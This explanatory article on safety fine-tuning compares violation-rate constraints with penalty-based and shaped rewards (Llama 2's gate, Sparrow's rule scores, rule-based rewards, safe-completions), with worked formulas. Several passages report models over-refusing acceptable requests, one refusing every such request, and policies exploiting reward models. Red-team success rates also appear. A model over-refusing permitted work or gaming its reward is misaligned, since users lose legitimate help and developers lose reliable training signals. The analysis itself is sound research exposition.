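# Constraint violation rate as a training objective for language models, compared with penalty-based safety fine-tuning

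## What is a violation rate, and how does it differ from a penalty?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use safety fine-tuning to train it to follow rules, such as a rule against explaining how to build a bomb. Much of this training uses a penalty. The developer scores each response for quality, subtracts something if the response breaks a rule, and trains the model towards higher totals. A developer can also train the model to control its violation rate, which is the fraction of its responses that break a rule. The training either makes this rate as low as possible or keeps it below a stated level, such as one response in a thousand.

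The two approaches overlap more than their names suggest. Understanding where they overlap requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains models by trial and reward.

### The language model as a policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the rule so that it collects more reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a simplified version of this scheme for language models. The model is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The whole response counts as one action. One prompt and one response form a complete episode, because in the standard set-up the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

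The reward usually comes from a second network, the reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy against those scores. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, write its standard objective in this form:

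$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of training prompts, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which is the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy trained to maximise its scores without this penalty will find bad responses that score well. The KL term is a penalty with a fixed weight, but it applies to any drift from the reference policy, whether or not the drift breaks a rule.

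During training, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored above a baseline and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. One such algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places in the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. PPO often gets its baseline from a learned estimator called a value head, and it clips each update to discourage large changes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt instead of using a value head. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a GRPO formula that takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.

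### Counting violations

A violation is a response that a stated rule classifies as unacceptable. Let $v(x,y)$ be 1 for a violating response and 0 otherwise. The judge decides which it is, and the judge may be a person, a classifier, a program or another language model. The violation rate is the average of $v$ over prompts and over the model's own sampling:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\,[v(x,y)] = \Pr(\text{violation})$$

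The average of a yes-or-no quantity is simply the probability of a yes.

A graded cost $c(x,y)$ measures how harmful a response is, with larger numbers for worse responses; in some methods, negative values mean that the response is safe. A developer can turn a graded cost into an event by choosing a cut-off and counting every response whose cost exceeds it. The original costs cannot be recovered from the count because it does not record their sizes.

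The formula for $V$ uses the response as its unit, and a different unit can give a very different rate for the same model. Suppose a model violates a rule in 0.1% of its responses, and each conversation has 20 responses. If the violations are independent, about 2% of conversations contain at least one. If they are concentrated in conversations where every response breaks the rule, the share can be as low as 0.1%. The gap is wider for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools or in a simulated world. An agent that breaks a rule twice in every 200-step episode has a violation rate of 1% per step and 100% per episode.

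Counting by prompt raises a similar problem. Suppose one model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, while another has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. Both have $V = 1\%$. If we run each prompt 100 times, the share of prompts with at least one failure is 1% for the first model and about 63% for the second.

A violation rate also depends on the choice of prompts. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) tested models on 700 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful when a moderation classifier gave it a harm probability above 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a violation rate of 55.3% before they trained it. Its rate on everyday traffic would be much lower. If one request in a thousand were of this type and the model never failed on the rest, the rate would be about 0.055%. The classifier's cut-off also affects the rate. Before they trained Qwen-3.5-4B,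 43% of its responses scored above 0.4, but only 10% scored above 0.707.

What counts as a violation can change between training and testing. During training, Entesari and Fazlyab used a fixed set of stored safe answers and counted a violation when the log-probability of an answer had fallen by more than 0.1 from its value under the reference model. They set the tolerated rate at 5%. On the 700 harmful requests, the resulting models scored between 34.0% and 79.4%. These scores don't contradict the 5% limit, which applies to drops in log-probability and doesn't measure how often the models produce harmful text.

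### Where limits on a probability come from

Operations researchers set limits of this kind in the 1950s. In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958), Charnes, Cooper and Symonds studied how to schedule heating-oil production when weather and demand are uncertain but a refinery must keep minimal supplies in store. A schedule that is safe in every conceivable winter may cost too much, or may not exist. Charnes and Cooper addressed planning under uncertainty more generally in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). In a chance-constrained problem, the planner permits violations up to a specified probability. That probability is the tolerated rate $\alpha$, so a rate constraint on a language model, $V(\pi) \le \alpha$, is a chance constraint.

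*Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) separates three goals that such a planner might have: the highest expected value, the lowest variance, or the highest probability of success. A developer who maximises reward under a limit on $V$ is close to the expected-value planner, and one who only minimises $V$ is closer to the planner who wants the highest probability of success. The analogy is limited because a refinery's schedule doesn't affect the weather, whereas part of the randomness in $V$ comes from the model's own sampling, which training changes.

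The idea also comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions. Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. In each state an agent picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds one or more cost functions and limits the expected total of each. The best policy has the highest expected reward of those that stay within every limit. If breaking a rule increases reward, this policy uses up its full allowance of violations, and it may have to choose some actions at random to do so exactly. Randomising is never necessary without constraints. Developers should expect a rate constraint on a language model to work the same way, so a 1% limit that conflicts with reward will tend to produce violations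 at about 1%.

The costs in this framework can be any numbers at all, which makes the ceilings hard to choose. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point to earlier experiments on simulated control tasks in which the researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first, just to find out what range of costs was normal. Roy and colleagues were interested in characters for video games, and they restricted the costs to yes-or-no indicators: 1 if the agent shows the behaviour at a given step, 0 if it does not. The expected total cost then factors neatly:

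$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{behaviour occurs}), \qquad Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less, and the probability uses the same discounted weights. Dividing the ceiling by $Z$ turns it into a frequency between 0 and 1. A designer can then specify that an agent stand in lava at most 1% of the time without knowing the scale of the costs. In the single-response setting of RLHF, this division is unnecessary because the episode has one step, so $Z$ is 1 and the expected value of $v$ is already a rate. Roy and colleagues measure the rate over steps, while Girgis and colleagues, who apply the idea to GRPO, measure it over whole trajectories.

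To hold the agent to the ceiling, Roy and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint that training itself adjusts. With a small step size $\eta$, the update for a rate constraint in its simplest form is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V(\pi) - \alpha)\big)$$

so the weight grows while the agent breaks the rule too often and shrinks while it has room to spare. The designer's stated frequency describes the final behaviour only if training does find a policy that meets the limit, and only if the limit conflicts with the reward in the first place.

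### Three choices behind "rate versus penalty"

The contrast between a rate and a penalty combines three decisions that a developer can make independently. The developer can measure whether a violation occurs or how large it is, can give that measure a fixed weight in training or set a limit on it, and can average over all prompts or enforce the rule on each one.

A violation rate measures how often a model breaks a rule, while a graded penalty also reflects how serious each violation is. Suppose that in one set of 1,000 responses, one has a penalty of 100 and the rest have none, and in a second set of 1,000, a hundred have a penalty of 1 each and the rest have none. The average penalty is 0.1 in both sets, but if any positive penalty counts as a violation, the violation rate is 0.1% in the first and 10% in the second. A developer who cares about how often users meet a bad response will want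 the violation rate. However, the rate treats a rude remark and a working recipe for nerve gas the same if one rule covers both. A graded penalty can distinguish them, but someone has to decide how many rude remarks equal one recipe.

Weight or level is a separate matter, and it is easiest to see with the event held fixed. The penalty version subtracts violations at a set price, the penalty weight $\lambda$:

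$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[v(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The constrained version states the outcome:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[v(x,y)] \le \alpha$$

With a fixed weight, the developer learns the violation rate only after training, and has to try again if it is too high.

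Roy and colleagues measured how tedious it can be to set penalty weights by hand. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty weight, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times it. With the marker rule alone, many of the seven weights gave a good agent. With the marker and lava rules together, 2 of 49 combinations gave an agent that kept both rules and still did its job well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. The penalties already applied to yes-or-no events, so these failures are evidence against hand-set weights but are not evidence about graded costs. The experiment also used a coarse grid of weights in a small game world. A finer search might have succeeded, and setting the weight is easier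 for a developer with a single safety rule.

Some methods combine a weight with a level. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, uses a fixed weight but applies the penalty only when the average cost rises above a stated threshold. Minimising the violation rate alone has the same effect as making the weight so large that reward no longer matters. A model could then satisfy a rule against harmful content by refusing every request, which would make it useless. Over-refusal, which means declining or diluting an answer to an acceptable request, is a milder form of the same failure. Practical methods therefore keep the reward in the objective.

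Stating a level does not guarantee that the trained model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF, an influential 2023 method that limits average harmfulness, on this point. It instead uses a framework that gives a probabilistic guarantee that the constraint holds.

The remaining choice is whether to enforce the limit on average or on each prompt or response. An average limit of 1% allows a model to fail on every question about one medicine if those questions make up no more than 1% of the prompts. A developer can prevent this by requiring $\Pr(v = 1 \mid x) \le \alpha$ for every prompt $x$, or, more strictly, by requiring every response to be safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) takes the stricter approach. It replaces the cost $c$,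 which is negative for safe responses, with $\max(c, 0)$ and requires the average to be zero. Because $\max(c, 0)$ is never negative, its average can be zero only if it is zero everywhere, so very safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. Likewise, a violation rate limit of exactly zero requires every response to be safe, so average and per-response limits differ only when $\alpha$ is above zero.

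*Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects enforcing the constraint on each response, arguing that this would require guarding against the worst case over all possible responses and would make training brittle. A language model that samples from its full distribution also gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so the probability of a violation can't be exactly zero. In practice, a per-response limit only pushes that probability very strongly towards zero.

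| Type of method | What it measures | How it enters training | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on violations | Event | Fixed weight | Average over prompts |
| Graded penalty or shaped reward | Magnitude | Fixed weight | Average over prompts |
| Penalty above a threshold | Magnitude | Fixed weight, active only above a stated level | Average over prompts |
| Expected-cost constraint | Magnitude | Stated level | Average over prompts |
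| High-confidence constraint | Magnitude | Stated level, with a probabilistic guarantee | Average over prompts |
| Rate constraint (chance constraint) | Event | Stated level | Average over prompts |
| Per-response constraint | Magnitude above the safe limit | Stated level of zero | Every response |

Two methods in this table often differ in more than one column, which complicates any experiment comparing them. Safe RLHF constrains expected cost, so if a rate constraint outperforms it, the gain may come from counting events. If a rate constraint outperforms a graded penalty, the gain may come from counting events, from specifying an allowed level, or from both. The cleanest comparison for a rate constraint is with a fixed penalty on the same yes-or-no violations, scored by the same judge on the same prompts.

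## How do developers build penalties and shaped rewards into safety training?

The safety rewards published by large AI developers are more elaborate than a fixed penalty for each yes-or-no violation. Developers have subtracted a graded penalty from the reward, switched to a separate safety score on risky prompts, added up scores for individual rules, and multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score. Each design produces one number per response, which the training algorithm uses like any other reward.

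To compare the designs, suppose a user asks how to start a car without its key. Response A gives working instructions, which the developer's rule forbids. Response B declines and suggests calling a locksmith. A helpfulness model scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.4, and a safety model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1, where 1 means fully safe. The graded cost $c$ is one minus the safety score, so it is 0.8 for A and 0 for B. If the developer trained on helpfulness alone, the language model would learn to give response A.

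### The weighted sum

The simplest design subtracts the cost at a fixed weight:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ and B scores 0.4, so A still wins. With $\lambda = 1$, A drops to 0.1 and B wins. The two responses tie at $\lambda = 0.625$, but that figure holds only for this pair. If the violating response were more useful, the weight would have to be larger for B to outscore it. If the developer retrains the reward model and its scores change scale, the old weight may no longer work.

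Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this design in *Safe RLHF* as a baseline for their own method, which limits average cost and adjusts the weight during training. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers about as often as harmless ones, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness over harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but those models improved less than the one trained with the adjustable weight.

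Their cost model may have made the effects of high weights worse. It gives safe responses negative costs, so subtracting the cost rewards responses for being extra safe. Suppose a harmless question has two safe replies: a good answer with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of −1, and a refusal with a reward of 0.2 and a cost of −3. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the answer scores 1.4 and the refusal scores 1.7, so training would favour the refusal even though neither reply breaks a rule. A penalty on the yes-or-no event $v$ would avoid this problem because it would be zero for every safe response.

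A finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, as it might have for Roy and colleagues' grid of weights. Dai and colleagues tried no weights between 2 and 5, and under some conditions a fixed penalty can give exactly the same model as a limit. Their own method also requires choosing an offset that controls how strict the limit is.

### Why a safety penalty is not reward shaping in the original sense

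Dai and colleagues call the fixed weighted sum "reward shaping", and other researchers use the term just as loosely. Shaping originally meant adding intermediate rewards, such as a small bonus for each step towards a goal, to help an agent learn a task faster. A poorly chosen bonus can change what the agent learns. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away can collect more reward by walking in circles than by reaching the goal.

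Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one kind of bonus avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding this reward never changes which policy is optimal.

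The proof works because most of the bonus terms cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second step, after discounting, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two $\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state except the last. If the last state has a potential of zero, the bonuses for the whole episode add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The bonuses therefore change every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also showed that other additions to the reward do not guarantee this unless the designer knows more about the decision process.

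In the single-response setting of RLHF, the starting state is the prompt, so the bonus is $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. Taking 5 points from both A and B still leaves A ahead by 0.5. A safety penalty with $\lambda = 1$ takes 0.8 from A and nothing from B, and the developer adds it to put B ahead. If each word is treated as a separate action, potential-based bonuses could steer the model while it writes, but they would cancel out by the end of the response and leave the ranking unchanged.

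The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to safety penalties. A penalty may leave the optimum unchanged on prompts where a safe response already scores highest, but it is meant to change the optimum on other prompts. The developer has to check the new optimum, because it could be a useful safe answer or a blanket refusal.

### The gate

Meta used a different design in 2023 to train Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness ($r_h$) and another for safety ($r_s$), partly because a single model struggled to learn both. A gate then chose which score to use:

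$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } r_s(x,y) < 0.15\\ r_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Meta rescaled the result and subtracted the usual KL penalty. The rescaling doesn't change which response has the higher score.

If Meta's researchers had tagged the car prompt as risky, A would score 0.2 and B would score 1, so B would win. Without the tag, A would receive its helpfulness score of 0.9 and beat B's 0.4, because A's safety score of 0.2 is just above the cut-off. If A's safety score were 0.1, its reward would be 0.1 and B would win. A small change in the safety score near the cut-off can therefore change the reward a lot.

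On Meta's safety test set, about 89% of the responses below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. Meta had to rely on the prompt tags to cover the rest. However, the helpfulness model has no influence on tagged prompts, so a curt refusal can beat a useful and safe answer if the refusal gets a slightly higher safety score. Meta included 10% helpfulness data in the safety model's training, which made the model better at choosing between two safe responses and probably reduced this problem.

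Meta also measured how often Llama 2-Chat refused legitimate requests. When trained on all of the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of prompts in the ordinary helpfulness test, but a much higher share of 210 prompts that Meta designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. False refusals rose on both sets as Meta added safety data. These results come from the full training recipe, which also included supervised examples of safe answers, so they don't isolate the gate's effect.

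### Scores for individual rules

A single safety score gives a developer little control over what a good refusal looks like. Another approach breaks the policy into separate rules, scores each one, and adds the scores to the general reward:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a score for rule $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight.

In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an experimental chatbot called Sparrow to follow a set of rules. Human raters checked its responses against one rule at a time. DeepMind used more than 14,000 of these annotated conversations to train a model that estimates whether the chatbot broke a given rule in a given conversation. Sparrow's reward combined these estimates with a score based on which answers people preferred.

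DeepMind (2022) asked participants to trick its dialogue model Sparrow into breaking its rules, and they succeeded 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. People also preferred Sparrow's answers more often than the baselines'. When they asked factual questions, they judged its answer plausible and supported by evidence 78% of the time. DeepMind had trained Sparrow to cite evidence as well as to follow rules, so the rule scores may have contributed little to the better answers. None of these figures measures over-refusal.

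Collecting so many human judgements is expensive, and they go out of date when the policy changes. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most of them at OpenAI with a language model that acts as a grader. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers write simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request".
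2. The grader answers yes or no to each statement, and its probability of answering yes becomes a score $\phi_i$. Further scores estimate whether the whole response is ideal, less good or unacceptable.
3. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model writes four responses of known quality, from an ideal one to one that breaks the policy.
4. An optimiser adjusts the weights until better responses outscore worse ones.

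The last step uses a hinge loss. If response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the loss for the pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + r_{\text{total}}(x,b) - r_{\text{total}}(x,a)\big)$$

which falls to zero once the better response leads by at least 1.

In the car example, B should rank above A. Using only their helpfulness scores, 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, the loss is $1 + 0.9 - 0.4 = 1.5$. Suppose the fitted weights are −2 for "contains the forbidden instructions" and +0.5 for "refuses politely". The grader assigns these statements probabilities of 0.95 and 0 for A, and 0.02 and 0.9 for B. A's total is $0.9 - 1.9 = -1.0$, and B's is $0.4 - 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.81$. B now leads by 1.81, which exceeds the margin of 1, so the loss is zero. A refusal that lectured the user would lose most of the 0.45 for politeness, so the same reward can prevent violations and improve the style of refusals.

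These scores are close to a penalty on yes-or-no events, except that they reflect the grader's uncertainty instead of being exactly 0 or 1. The optimiser sets the weights, so the developer doesn't have to guess them. But the hinge loss only ranks responses and doesn't include a tolerated violation rate. A model can still produce many violations even when the reward ranks every pair correctly.

Mu and colleagues compared their model with one they had trained only for helpfulness and one that also learned from human safety ratings. The automated test used the same kind of grader as the training, but on different prompts, so the human evaluation is a useful check on its results.

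| Training | Unsafe outputs (human evaluation) | Over-refusals (human evaluation) | Unsafe outputs (automated) | Over-refusals (automated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based model because it scores best on F1, a measure that combines safety and usefulness. F1 weights a percentage point of unsafe outputs about the same as a percentage point of over-refusals. A developer with a 1% limit on unsafe outputs would instead prefer the model with human safety ratings, because it meets that limit in both tests while the rule-based model exceeds it in both.

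After its first training run, the human-ratings model scored perfectly on safety but refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. The annotators' comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model had not learned to give low scores to refusals of harmless requests. Mu and colleagues had to repair the data before they could use the human-ratings model as a baseline.

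### The product of helpfulness and safety

In 2025, OpenAI adopted another design for GPT-5, safe-completion training, which scores the model's answer. It was meant to solve a problem with earlier OpenAI models, which learned to judge whether the user's request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning model o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting fireworks material when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

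It starts with supervised examples that teach the model to choose between answering in full, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with an explanation and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each response between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by offering good alternatives. The reward is their product:

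$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = h(x,y)\cdot s(x,y)$$

Response A earns $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and response B earns $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, so B gets the higher reward without any penalty weight. Since the cost $c$ is $1 - s$, the product equals $h - hc$, which is a weighted sum with the helpfulness score $h$ in place of $\lambda$. A more helpful response therefore loses more reward for each unit of cost.

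A bare refusal with $h = 0$ receives zero reward, the same as the worst violation, so the product alone does not favor the refusal. A good refusal receives more than a violation because it gets credit for indirect help. A borderline violation can still receive more reward than a safe response. If A's safety score were 0.5, its reward would be 0.45, higher than B's. The developer no longer sets $\lambda$, but the safety model's scale for minor violations has much the same effect.

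Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models they trained to differ only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the matched pair, reviewers judged 10% of the safe-completion model's responses unsafe, compared with 13% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. They judged 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses unsafe, compared with 15% for o3, and found GPT-5 Thinking's response more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

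The matched pair is the better evidence, and it shows a much clearer gain in helpfulness than in safety. OpenAI's automated grader also found large gains in helpfulness, but its scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives a higher one, and the safe-completion model was trained to offer these. The human reviewers' preference is more convincing because they used no such scale. However, the matched pair tests new supervised examples and a new reward together, so the product formula may not account for all of the improvement.

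The training also made the remaining violations less severe. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. A violation rate would not show this improvement. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model broke the rules slightly more often on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

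Other developers have also moved away from flat refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, describes a growing body of training research that rewards explanations and safer alternatives. It can be hard to tell which formula is behind such a change. Yuan and colleagues summarise Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as describing a preference for responses that both follow the policy and are more helpful. That description would fit a weighted sum, a gate, a product, or ordinary comparison data with no separate safety score.

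### Measuring a rate without training for one

None of these formulas includes the tolerated rate $\alpha$, but the developers count violations after training. Meta made violation percentage its main safety measure for Llama 2-Chat. Three annotators rated each response to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale, and a response counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Meta also tracked how many successful attacks its expert testers wrote per person per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

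Meta's comparison of Llama 2-Chat with the Falcon model shows why developers report a second measure alongside the violation rate. Falcon's violation rate was similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but its average rating was much lower. Falcon's answers were often only a sentence or two long, which left less room for unsafe content but also made them less useful.

OpenAI's safe-completions work is an especially clear example of the switch from measuring how severe a violation is to recording whether one occurred. During training, the reward model gives partial credit to responses with minor violations. Afterwards, the automated grader labels each response either safe or unsafe. The human reviewers used a four-point scale, which Yuan and colleagues split at the midpoint to get the 10% figure.

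A developer can lower a measured rate by changing the penalty weight, the gate's cut-off, the rule weights, the scale of the safety score or the training prompts. Mu and colleagues traded off unsafe outputs against over-refusals by changing the ratio between prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, without changing the reward formula.

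## When do a penalty and a limit on the violation rate give the same model?

A developer who subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation is already training on the violation rate. The average of $v$ over prompts and responses is $V(\pi)$, so taking $\lambda$ off the reward of every violating response lowers the average reward by exactly $\lambda V(\pi)$. A developer who sets a limit instead, $V(\pi) \le \alpha$, can fold it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier:

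$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,(V(\pi) - \alpha)$$

This expression, the Lagrangian, differs from the penalty objective only by the term $\lambda\alpha$. For any given $\lambda$, that term is the same for every model, so the two objectives have the same best model.

Every penalty weight corresponds to some limit on the violation rate. Suppose a developer trains with a fixed weight, finds the best possible model for it, and measures a violation rate of 2%. Any model that broke the rule no more often and did better on the rest of the objective would have scored higher under the penalty, so no such model exists. The developer could have reached the same model by setting a limit of 2%. However, a limit may not correspond to any penalty weight. To match a limit of 1%, the developer needs a weight whose best model breaks the rule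 1% of the time, and such a weight doesn't always exist.

### Why the rate cannot be the whole objective

Minimising $V$ alone would remove the need to choose a weight or a limit, but a model that refuses every request would then tie for the best score with one that answers harmless questions well and declines dangerous ones.

To break the tie, the developer has to bring helpfulness back. One option is a helpfulness floor, which minimises $V$ among models whose average reward is at least some level $h$. Another is a rate ceiling, which maximises reward among models with $V \le \alpha$. The third is the weighted sum from the previous section, $\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda V$. To compare them, suppose that training can produce only three models, and ignore the KL term for now:

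| Model | Average helpfulness | Violation rate | Score at $\lambda = 1$ | Score at $\lambda = 10$ | Score at $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.9 | 5% | 0.85 | 0.40 | −4.10 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 1% | 0.79 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Refuser | 0.2 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 1% each select Careful. The weighted sum selects Careful for weights between 2.5 and 60, Eager for lower weights, and Refuser for higher ones.

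The three options fail differently when the developer picks a bad number. A floor of 0.85 selects Eager, which has a 5% violation rate, because a floor doesn't limit violations. A ceiling of 0.5% selects Refuser, because nothing in it requires the model to be useful. A badly chosen weight can select either of these models.

A very large weight leads to blanket refusal only if every more helpful model that training could produce sometimes breaks the rule. If training could also produce a model with a helpfulness of 0.7 and no violations, that model would score higher than Refuser at every weight.

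### How a penalty changes the odds of a violation

With the KL term included, the best model for a given weight has an exact formula, provided that the model can assign any probabilities it likes to the responses. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it for a graded cost, and the same steps work for $v$. For a single prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is

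$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \lambda v(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Now define a candidate policy

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda v(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the sum turns it into $\beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi_\lambda$ itself.

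Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the policy that the developer would get by training on reward alone with the same $\beta$. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that this policy breaks the rule on prompt $x$, and $p_\lambda(x)$ the probability after adding the penalty. The penalty multiplies the weight of each violating response by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$ and leaves the weight of each safe response alone. The odds of a violation, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a safe response, therefore shrink by the same factor on every prompt:

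$$\frac{p_\lambda(x)}{1 - p_\lambda(x)} = e^{-\lambda/\beta}\;\frac{p_0(x)}{1 - p_0(x)}$$

The penalty does not change the relative probabilities of safe responses. If the reward-trained model is three times as likely to answer a harmless question as to refuse it, and both replies are safe, the penalised model is also three times as likely to answer. In this idealised setting, a correctly judged penalty on $v$ therefore does not cause over-refusal. When real training does cause it, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as a judge that marks good answers as violations or a network that cannot change its behaviour on one prompt without changing it on others.

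### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose the reward-trained model breaks the rule on 10% of its responses to one prompt and 90% of its responses to another. The developer wants to bring the first prompt's violation rate down to 0.1%. The odds of a violation have to fall from $0.1/0.9$ to $0.001/0.999$, a factor of 111, so the penalty weight has to be $\beta \ln 111$, or about $4.71\beta$. The same weight divides the second prompt's odds by 111, from 9 to about 0.081, which is a violation rate of about 7.5%.

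If users send the two prompts equally often, the overall rate at this weight is 3.8%. The table gives the results for larger weights.

| Penalty weight | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| $4.71\beta$ | 0.1% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| $6.10\beta$ | 0.025% | 1.98% | 1.0% |
| $6.79\beta$ | 0.012% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

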